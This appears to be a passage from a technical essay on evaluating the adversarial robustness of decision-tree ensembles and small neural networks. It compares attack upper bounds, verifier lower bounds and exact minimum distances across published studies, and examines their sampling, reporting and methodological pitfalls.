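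(Σ r̄ᵢ) / (Σ r*ᵢ) = Σ wᵢ (r̄ᵢ / r*ᵢ), where wᵢ = r*ᵢ / Σ r*ⱼ.

In the example, the second input has 29 times the weight of the first, so the ratio of averages mostly reflects the attack's performance on robust inputs. An attack could be far from the minimum on every fragile input and still score well.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient-based method, on a neural network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In 90 runs, the attack tried to make the network misclassify each of 10 MNIST digits as each of the nine other digits. In each run, the exact solver Reluplex started from the attack's adversarial example and searched for the one closest to the original image.

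Only six runs finished in L1. The attack's average distance was 1.94 and the exact minimum averaged 1.731, about 11% lower, but the average improvement over the six runs was 34.9%. Carlini and colleagues consider six runs too few for a conclusion about the attack, though the same pattern appears in 64 finished runs on a network trained on adversarial examples, where the averages of 6.44 and 6.36 differ by about 1% but the average improvement was 6.3%.

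The ratio of averages measures how much an attack overstates a model's average robustness, while the average of ratios measures how far off the attack tends to be on a single input. A few inputs with a tiny r* can dominate the average of ratios, so the median is worth reporting too.

### Different inputs in the two averages

A ratio of averages is meaningful only if both averages cover the same inputs. For the ordinary models, Zhang and colleagues averaged LT-Attack's distances over 500 inputs. The exact program was too slow to run on that many inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS, so its L∞ averages on those datasets cover only 50. Chen and colleagues did the same with their verifier.

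With 50 inputs, chance matters. If r* varies between inputs by about as much as its own mean (a standard deviation equal to the mean), the average of 50 has a standard error of 14%, compared with about 4.5% for 500. The exact L∞ averages for the same models show differences of this size and larger:

| Model | 2019 verifier paper | 2020 attack comparison | 2020 verifier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
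| Ordinary MNIST | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Robust MNIST | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.278 |
| Robust Fashion-MNIST | 0.091 | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Robust ijcnn1 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| Robust diabetes | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.121 |

**MNIST.** The verifier's average on the ordinary model was 0.011 in both papers. Dividing it by the 2019 exact average of 0.011 gives the ratio of 1.00 in Chen and colleagues' table. Dividing it by the 2020 exact average of 0.014 gives 0.79. Rounding can't explain the difference, because it could raise the second ratio to at most 0.85.

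The lower figure is more plausible, because a verifier that merges only a few of 400 trees at a time is unlikely to be exact on almost every input. The same method reached 83.5% of r* on MNIST models that Devos and colleagues trained themselves.

LT-Attack's ratio of 2.07 is equally uncertain. With the 2019 exact average, it would be 0.029/0.011 = 2.6. The L2 ratio of 1.67 is more reliable because both its averages cover 500 inputs.

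For the robustly trained ijcnn1 model, the exact minimum averages 0.022 in one of the 2020 tables and 0.036 in another. The first table prints a ratio of 1.14, which divides the attack's average of 0.025 over 5,000 inputs by an exact average over at most 1,000. In the second table, both methods ran on 500 inputs, and the attack's average of 0.038 gives a ratio of 1.06. Rounding alone cannot explain the difference between the two ratios.

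Dividing the attack's 0.025 from one table by the exact 0.036 from the other gives a ratio of 0.69, which is impossible because no attack can find a perturbation smaller than the minimum. The choice of table also determines whether robust training appears to have worked, because the ordinary model's average r* of 0.031 lies between the two figures for the robust model.

Sampling does not explain every difference. The diabetes dataset has only 154 test inputs, so both 2020 tables should cover all of them, yet the exact average is 0.112 in one and 0.121 in the other. LT-Attack's average also rose, from 0.113 to 0.122, so its ratio to the exact average stayed at 1.01. This suggests that the set of inputs changed, not the solver's accuracy. One possible cause is that inputs the model misclassifies were handled differently.

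The stable diabetes ratio illustrates an advantage of running both methods on the same inputs. An unusually robust sample then raises both averages, and much of the effect cancels out in the ratio.

On webspam, the verifier's average bound for the ordinary model fell from 0.0005 in 2019 to 0.0002 in 2020, while r* was almost unchanged at 0.00076 and 0.0008. The ratio therefore fell from 0.66 to about 0.25. The verifier's settings had probably changed, because it took 0.404 seconds per input in 2019 and 9.79 seconds in 2020.

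### Inputs and models that the solver cannot finish

The ratio can be computed only for inputs on which an exact solver finishes, and solvers finish more often on some inputs than on others. If researchers leave out the unfinished runs, the remaining inputs may not be representative.

In Carlini and colleagues' L∞ test on the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of 90 runs. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on those 38 and 0.063 on all 90, so it averaged about 0.078 on the other 52. Reluplex mostly finished where an adversarial example was close by. The reported improvement of 11.6% covers only the 38 finished runs, and the attack may do better or worse on the rest.

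Including the unfinished runs creates a different bias. For those runs, Carlini and colleagues used the closest adversarial example the solver had found before timing out. That distance is only an upper bound on r*, so dividing by it makes the attack look better than it is. The average improvement over all 90 runs was 6.0%, about half the figure for the finished runs.

Choosing the inputs before running the solver avoids the selection problem as long as every run finishes. A sample of 50 inputs that meets both conditions is small but not necessarily biased.

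Comparisons between models need the same care because training affects solving time. Reluplex finished 81 runs on the network trained on adversarial examples but only 38 on the ordinary one, so Carlini and colleagues compared the networks on the 35 runs that finished for both. The average minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the attack's average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack alone would therefore have given nearly the same estimate of the improvement from adversarial training. Relying on RBA-Appr alone on MNIST would have led to the wrong conclusion about the training method.

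*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* notes that different defences produce differently structured trees, which can make exact verification easier or harder. A comparison restricted to inputs on which the solver finishes may therefore exclude far more inputs for one defence than for another.

Some models, such as Kantchelian and colleagues' hardened one, have no ratio because the solver did not finish. Dividing r̄ by the attack's ratio on smaller models can badly misestimate r* for such a model, because the ratio can differ greatly between models. For example, Cube's ratio was 4 on the ordinary MNIST model. On the robust model, which has the same number of trees, Cube's average distance was 0.296. Dividing by 4 would give an estimate of 0.074, but the true average was 0.270.

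Carlini and colleagues justify small-scale tests by arguing that a defence that fails on large problems will probably fail on small ones too, where a solver can expose it. This supports using small models to reject bad defences, but a defence or an attack that does well on a small model may still do badly on a large one, as they acknowledge for defences.

Comparing attacks at one fixed radius is a less demanding check because it doesn't require finding the minimum. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* compared its simple attack with a search designed for trees on the same malicious network flows. At a radius of 0.2, the random forest still detected 99.8% of flows under the simple attack and 99.7% under the tree search. For XGBoost, both figures were 99.7%. This suggests that the simple attack missed few adversarial examples at that radius, but it does not show how close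 its examples were to the minimum.

### What to report with a ratio

Both methods should run on the same inputs, chosen before either one starts. Publishing r̄ and r* for each input, with enough digits for the smallest distances, would let readers calculate either kind of average. It would also expose errors, since an attack's ratio should never fall below 1 by more than the solver's tolerance can explain.

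Several runs on the same input are not independent evidence. Carlini and colleagues found that when the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for the others too. For one image of a 9, the exact minima were 21% to 47% better than the attack's results. Ninety runs on ten images therefore provide less evidence than runs on ninety different images would.

The distribution of results can be more informative than the average. In Devos and colleagues' 1,260 searches on MNIST, Veritas certified a larger radius than the merging verifier in 15.5% of cases, and the two tied in the rest. An average would have spread this improvement over all the searches. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison of 35 runs, adversarial training increased the average minimum more than fourfold but reduced the minimum in seven runs, by an average of 12.8%.

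For covtype and Fashion-MNIST, Zhang and colleagues plot the share of adversarial examples below each distance. The curves for the attacks cover 500 inputs and those for the exact program cover 50, so readers can't match them input by input. A median ratio, a high percentile and the worst case would show how often the attack's result is far from the minimum.

Readers also need to know how many exact runs finished and how the average treats the unfinished ones. For an unfinished run, the solver's lower and upper bounds on r* give a range for the ratio. Reporting that range is better than leaving the input out or treating the distance to the solver's best example as the exact minimum.

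Finally, a ratio depends on the time and settings a method was given. Chen and colleagues tested a label-only attack by Cheng and colleagues, an earlier relative of SignOPT, on the ordinary MNIST model. It reached an average distance of 0.070 in 11.1 seconds per input, while SignOPT, tested on the same model a year later, averaged 0.195 in 3.7 seconds. The extra time may not fully explain the difference, because the studies used different machines and settings. Neither distance describes what label-only attacks can achieve in general.

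Time limits can also change how verifiers compare. Devos and colleagues report in the 2021 version of their paper that Veritas has its greatest advantage under strict time limits. In the 2020 version, they allowed 10 seconds and 4 GB of memory for each bound calculation, and measured how long Veritas took to match merging's best bound. Veritas was faster in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. This comparison holds the quality of the bound fixed, so neither method can look better just because it ran longer.

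## Using both bounds when the exact minimum is unknown

The exact solver may not finish on a large model, leaving a developer with only an attack and a verifier. Together they give an interval from r̲ to r̄ that must contain r*. In the three-tree model, the crude verifier certifies a radius of 0.1 and the crude attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3, so r* lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

The quotient r̄/r̲ measures the relative width of the interval. It is the product of the two methods' errors:

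r̄/r̲ = (r̄/r*) × (r*/r̲).

Both factors are at least 1, so neither can be larger than the quotient. In the example the quotient is 3, so neither bound is off by more than a factor of 3. The quotient does not show how the error is divided between the two bounds. Here the attack is off by a factor of 1.5 and the verifier by a factor of 2, but the quotient would also be 3 if either one were exact and the other were off by a factor of 3.

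The geometric mean, √(r̄ × r̲), gives a single estimate within a factor of √(r̄ / r̲) of the true minimum. In the example, the estimate is 0.173 and the true value is 0.2. The quotient r̄ / r̲ is undefined when the verifier certifies no radius above zero, but the interval is still valid.

### Finding the loose bound

For the ordinary MNIST model under the L1 norm, Zhang and colleagues report an average lower bound of 0.013 from the verifier and an average upper bound of 0.341 from the attack, a ratio of about 26. They also solved this case exactly on 50 inputs and found an average minimum r* of 0.207. The attack's average is therefore 1.65 times the true value, while the verifier's is about one-sixteenth of it. Most of the gap comes from the verifier, so even a perfect attack would only reduce the ratio to 16.

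If no exact results exist, a developer can run a stronger version of each method, such as an attack with more starting points or a verifier with more merging, and see which bound improves. A large improvement shows that the original bound was loose. If a bound doesn't change, it may be tight, or the stronger version may have the same weakness as the original. Solving a small random sample of inputs exactly is more informative, if the solver can finish them.

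For small models, the gap between the bounds may be too small to matter. On the breast-cancer model with four trees, the lower and upper L1 bounds are 0.367 and 0.372, so both are within about 1.5% of r*.

### Comparing two models by their intervals

If model A's upper bound is below model B's lower bound, then B is more robust than A. Showing this requires a good attack on A and a good verifier for B. A's lower bound and B's upper bound limit the size of the difference but don't affect which model is more robust.

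The table applies this to Zhang and colleagues' L∞ averages for ordinary and robustly trained models. The last two columns show how many times larger r* became with robust training, first as a range calculated from the bounds and then as the ratio of the exact averages. The low end of the range is the robust model's lower bound divided by the ordinary model's upper bound, and the high end is the robust model's upper bound divided by the ordinary model's lower bound.

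| Dataset | Ordinary: r̲ to r̄ | r̄/r̲ | Robust: r̲ to r̄ | r̄/r̲ | Increase, from bounds | Increase, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.220–0.235 | 1.07 | 0.414–0.415 | 1.00 | 1.8 to 1.9 | 1.9 |
| diabetes | 0.047–0.059 | 1.26 | 0.119–0.122 | 1.03 | 2.0 to 2.6 | 2.2 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.027–0.033 | 1.22 | 0.032–0.038 | 1.19 | 0.97 to 1.4 | 1.2 |
| covtype | 0.021–0.032 | 1.52 | 0.031–0.047 | 1.52 | 0.97 to 2.2 | 1.6 |
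| HIGGS | 0.002–0.004 | 2.0 | 0.005–0.010 | 2.0 | 1.3 to 5.0 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.053–0.097 | 1.83 | 0.311–0.331 | 1.06 | 3.2 to 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.012–0.028 | 2.33 | 0.075–0.098 | 1.31 | 2.7 to 8.2 | 6.0 |
| MNIST | 0.011–0.029 | 2.64 | 0.255–0.298 | 1.17 | 8.8 to 27 | 20 |
| webspam | 0.0002–0.001 | 5.0 | 0.011–0.016 | 1.45 | 11 to 80 | 18 |

The two MNIST intervals are far apart, so the bounds alone show that robust training raised the average r* on the tested inputs. Computing both bounds for the robust model took about 8 seconds per input, compared with 13 minutes for the exact program. The bounds are enough to determine which model has the higher average r* on seven of the nine datasets, including HIGGS, where both quotients are 2.

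On covtype and ijcnn1 the intervals overlap slightly, so robust training may have made the model a little less robust. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the overlap is only 0.001 and the averages are given to three decimal places. For the robust covtype model, Chen and colleagues reported an average best-path lower bound of 0.035 in 2019, which is above the ordinary model's upper bound of 0.032. If that bound held on the same inputs, it would prove that robust training helped on covtype.

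Even when the quotient is large, improving the tighter method can be enough to show which of two models is more robust. In L1, the ordinary MNIST model has an upper bound of 0.341 and the robust one has a lower bound of 0.270, so their intervals overlap even though the exact averages, 0.207 and 1.72, differ by a factor of eight. The verifier causes most of the width of both intervals, but a stronger attack could also separate them by lowering the ordinary model's upper bound below 0.270. This is possible because that model's exact average is 0.207.

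All of this concerns averages. Even when the average r* is higher, r* can be lower for some inputs, and identifying them requires both bounds for each input. With these bounds, a developer can also combine methods by keeping, for each input, the smallest distance that any attack found and the largest radius that any verifier certified. The resulting interval is at least as narrow as the one from the best single pair of methods, and often narrower, because different methods do well on different inputs.

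### What a weak attack does to a comparison

Comparing two models by attack results alone is safe only if the attack is about equally good on both. The apparent improvement from robust training is the true one multiplied by the attack's tightness ratio on the robust model and divided by its ratio on the ordinary model. On MNIST, the attacks had much worse ratios on the ordinary model, so they all understated the improvement:

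| Method | Ordinary model | Robust model | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| LT-Attack | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Exact program | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |

The factor of 19 is approximate, because the attacks' averages cover more inputs than the exact averages do (500 versus 50 for the ordinary model, and 5,000 versus at most 1,000 for the robust one). But sampling is unlikely to explain the difference between 2.6 and 19. SignOPT's distances were about 14 times too large on the ordinary model and only 1.9 times too large on the robust one.

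Using both bounds would have revealed the problem without any exact result. Allowing for rounding, the bounds in the previous table put the increase between 8.6 and 28 times. Only LT-Attack's figure falls within that range, unlike those from SignOPT, HopSkipJump and Cube.

The distortion can also go the other way. If a defence makes an attack less effective without removing the adversarial examples, the attack finds examples farther from the input, and the defence appears to work.

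### Counting inputs at a fixed radius

Many evaluations fix a radius ε and count inputs instead of measuring distances. The true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. Attacks and verifiers bound it as follows:

1. If a verifier certifies a correctly classified input, no adversarial example exists within ε, so the input counts towards the true robust accuracy. The verified accuracy can't be higher than the true one.
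2. If a correctly classified input is robust, every attack on it fails. It therefore counts towards the accuracy under attack, which can't be lower than the true one.

Hence

verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The difference between the accuracy under attack and the verified accuracy is the share of undecided inputs, for which the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier did not prove robustness. With the crude methods, the three-tree model's input (0.5, 0.5) is undecided at radii 0.15 and 0.25. If its prediction is correct, it counts towards the accuracy under attack at those radii but not towards the verified accuracy. At 0.05 it counts towards both, and at 0.35 towards neither.

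The upper count, but not the lower one, should also include inputs on which an exact solver times out or Cascioli and colleagues' pruned search finds no adversarial example. Leaving undecided inputs out of the total, or counting them as robust without saying so, can turn a bound into an unsupported estimate.

### Two-sided error rates for boosted trees

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* reports both bounds next to exact results, but as error rates, so the attack now gives the lower bound and the verifier the upper bound. The lower bound on the true robust error is the share of inputs misclassified either as given or after the attack, which is Cube with 20 iterations. The upper bound, the certified error, is the share of inputs left without a certificate by the verifier, which simply sums each tree's worst reachable leaf.

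The table gives the attack error, exact error and certified error, in percent, for boosted trees of depth 4. The second training method adds Cube's adversarial examples to the training data. The third minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, based on the same sum over trees that the verifier uses.

| Dataset | L∞ radius | Ordinary training | Trained on Cube examples | Trained on the upper bound |
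|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 81.0 / 81.0 / 81.8 | 19.7 / 27.0 / 27.0 | 6.6 / 6.6 / 6.6 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 51.3 / 55.2 / 61.7 | 45.5 / 46.8 / 46.8 | 35.7 / 35.7 / 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 37.6 / 41.6 / 47.1 | 24.6 / 24.8 / 24.8 | 21.3 / 21.3 / 21.4 |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 59.1 / 90.7 / 96.0 | 7.1 / 9.0 / 9.5 | 1.3 / 1.3 / 1.4 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 89.6 / 89.6 / 100 | 15.1 / 15.1 / 15.9 | 3.8 / 3.8 / 4.1 |
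| Sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 84.0 / 99.8 / 99.9 | 13.2 / 14.1 / 14.2 | 7.7 / 8.0 / 8.1 |
| Traffic signs, 100 limit against roadworks | 0.031 | 5.8 / 6.0 / 6.1 | 5.7 / 8.4 / 8.4 | 4.7 / 4.7 / 4.7 |
| Traffic signs, 30 limit against 70 | 0.031 | 31.1 / 31.4 / 32.6 | 24.7 / 26.7 / 26.8 | 20.9 / 20.9 / 21.4 |

The bounds differ by at most half a percentage point on the models in the last column, and on three datasets they are equal to one decimal place. This is partly because the training favours models on which the plain sum is accurate. On the ordinary model for 1 against 5, the attack and certified errors are 37 points apart. Most of that gap is between the attack error and the exact error, the opposite of the L1 case on MNIST.

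A bound is easily confused with the exact value. The paper's main table gives an exact error of 37.6% for the ordinary cod-rna model, but the appendix lists 37.6% as the attack error and 41.6% as the exact error.

The bounds that take little compute are enough to rank the last training method first on all eight datasets, because its certified error is always below the attack errors of the other two models. They also prove that training on Cube examples was better than ordinary training on every dataset except the first pair of traffic signs, where the intervals overlap.

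Using both bounds also reduces the work left for an exact solver, which only has to settle the undecided inputs. Of the 2,027 test images for 1 against 5, about 750 are undecided on the ordinary model and about two on the model trained on the upper bound. Solving time will usually fall by a smaller proportion than the number of inputs, because undecided inputs tend to be the hard ones.

For the full ten-class MNIST model, computing the exact robust error of 12.5% on the whole test set took 5.5 days, while computing the certified error of 15.8% took 4.6 seconds. The exact computation took that long even though Andriushchenko and Hein had made the exact program about 100 times faster on average by checking only whether an adversarial example exists within the radius. The certified error is enough for someone who only needs to know that the robust error is below 20%.

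### Training on an attack's own examples

When the training data included Cube's examples, the attack error on the 100-limit and roadworks signs fell from 5.8% to 5.7%, but the exact error rose from 6.0% to 8.4%. The training had made the model less robust, but someone using only the attack would have seen almost no effect.

Trees of depth 8 on the same task give a clearer case:

| Training | Attack error | Exact error | Certified error |
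|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 19.7% | 20.8% |
| On Cube examples | 6.1% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| On the upper bound | 10.5% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

The Cube attack found nearly every vulnerable input on the ordinary model. On the model trained on examples generated by Cube, the error Cube measured was less than half the exact error. Ranking the models by this measured error therefore put that model first, ahead of the one that was actually the most robust. The training reduced the exact error by 6.4 points, but the error measured by Cube fell by 13.5 points.

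A likely reason is that Cube only tries the ends of each feature's allowed interval. Training on these points can correct the predictions there but leave adversarial boxes in between. The verifier covers the whole region, so this does not affect the certified error, which was within 0.2 points of the exact error here.

Training on examples produced by an attack still lowered the exact error on seven of the eight datasets at depth 4 and on all eight at depth 8. But the same attack is a poor way to measure the improvement.

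### Exact tests on small tabular models

If an exact solver can handle a model, it can check robustness at a fixed radius without either bound. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* used an exact solver to compare eight training methods on six mostly tabular datasets with at most 10,000 samples each. Checking a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. On each dataset, the slowest method's models took about 100 times as long to check as the fastest method's.

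The differences in robustness were largest on a dataset for detecting payment fraud. The table shows the medians for six of the methods. Groot and Robust RF produce random forests, while Robust Trees and Robust Boost (Andriushchenko and Hein's method) produce boosted models.

| Training method | Accuracy | True robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
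| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Robust Trees | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Robust RF | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| Groot | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |

These figures depend on the radius, which the study set separately for each dataset by searching for the one at which an ordinary random forest loses 10% of its correct predictions. On the fraud data this was about 0.00015, yet the ordinary forests in the table lose 87% of theirs at that radius. Perhaps many inputs have an r* very close to it, so that small differences in a forest's settings put r* above or below the radius. Testing several radii would show whether a result depends on the exact choice.

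High robust accuracy can also be trivial. A model that always predicts the same class has no adversarial examples, and its robust accuracy equals that class's share of the data. The study suggests that some of its boosted models may have become more robust by mostly predicting the majority class. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore include the class proportions, even when the bounds are tight.

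Checking robustness can take up most of the time needed to develop a model. The study tuned each method's settings by training and checking many candidate models. For Groot and Robust RF, checking took 10 to 100 times as long as training, so the solver checked only a small set of validation inputs for each candidate.

The researchers also tried Zhang and colleagues' attack as a faster substitute, but it gave "inconsistent results" in preliminary tests. They call this "heuristic verification", although a failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. Selecting candidates by their accuracy under attack can favour models on which this attack often fails, even if they are not robust. The paper suggests Chen and colleagues' approximate verifier as another way to save time. Its errors would understate robustness, but it would favour models that are easy to verify.

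### A robustness score without a verifier

The July 2026 cybersecurity study *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* uses only attacks. It scores random forests and XGBoost models with a "Robustness Index", the average accuracy under attack over radii from 0 to 0.3. The features have a standard deviation of 1, so the largest radius is 0.3 standard deviations.

The index is closely related to r̄. A correctly classified input counts as robust at every radius below the distance at which the attack first succeeds, so the index is roughly the average of these distances, each capped at 0.3 and divided by 0.3, with misclassified inputs counting as zero. For the three-tree model and radii up to 0.4, the true index is 0.5, while the crude attack would give 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the crude verifier would give 0.25. An index from an attack is an upper bound on the true index, just as r̄ is an upper bound on r*.

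On a dataset of phishing links, the XGBoost model scored 0.980 under ZOO, 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.362 under Square Attack. The lowest score is the most informative, and the paper rightly recommends reporting the result of the strongest available attack. The paper says that Square Attack reveals "genuine vulnerability", which is true in that every success is an actual adversarial example for the model. But 0.362 is only an upper bound. Square Attack had 150 queries per input, and the paper acknowledges that larger budgets would probably lower the scores.

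The study then retrained the models on data that included adversarial examples from Square Attack, equal in number to 25% of the original training set. On the phishing data, XGBoost's score under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. This corresponds to a rise in the average distance at which the attack succeeded, with the cap, from about 0.11 to 0.23 standard deviations. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.001.

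This shows that the same attack, with the same budget, now fails much more often, but it does not prove that the model became more robust. The true index was at most 0.372 before retraining and is at most 0.755 after it, and both bounds could hold even if robustness had stayed the same or fallen. A real improvement is more likely, given how large the rise is and how often such training helped in Andriushchenko and Hein's exact tests. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the same attack supplied the training examples and measured the result. On the traffic signs, using one attack for both purposes doubled the apparent gain.

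The paper's strongest claim concerns a second dataset, of network traffic. After retraining, XGBoost's scores on this dataset rose under all three attacks, by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.081 under HopSkipJump and 0.045 under ZOO. The paper takes this as a sign of "genuine boundary hardening rather than attack-specific tuning". Agreement between attacks is better evidence than a single attack, and HopSkipJump works quite differently from Square Attack. ZOO's result adds little, since the paper shows that ZOO barely works on XGBoost. All three scores are still upper bounds, so they can rise together without the true index rising.

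On the phishing data, the random forest's score under Square Attack fell from 0.769 to 0.720 after retraining, which the paper attributes to training with too large a perturbation. The same kind of forest scored 0.793 in the paper's main comparison, so two measurements before retraining differ by 0.024, about half the size of the drop.

The low scores support firmer conclusions than the rising ones. The retrained forest for network traffic had an accuracy of 0.07 under attack at the largest radius, so for 93% of the tested inputs it was either wrong before the attack or shown not to be robust at that radius.

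The attacks change each feature freely, so they can produce network records that no real traffic would generate. For example, the two values of a binary feature are always at least two standard deviations apart, so a change of at most 0.3 can never turn one into the other. Ruling out impossible inputs removes adversarial examples and can only raise r*, so the scores may be too low for a realistic attacker. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude that its scores are "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty". The scores may also be too high, because the attacks miss some adversarial examples.

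A verifier could show whether retraining helped. Running it at each radius gives a verified index, which is a lower bound on the true index. If the retrained phishing model's verified index were above 0.372 on the same test inputs, its robustness would certainly have improved, even if that index were far below 0.755. The paper describes certified robustness as work on differentiable models, but verifiers for tree ensembles had already existed for years.

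Even exact results may be feasible. The phishing XGBoost model has 200 trees of depth at most 6, and the study attacked 300 inputs. On Zhang and colleagues' webspam model, which has 100 trees of depth 8, the exact program averaged about half a minute per input. At that speed, 300 inputs would take about two and a half hours per model, and r* for each input would give the true robust accuracy at every radius. Solving times vary too much between models to guarantee this, but a run that stopped early would still return a lower and an upper bound.
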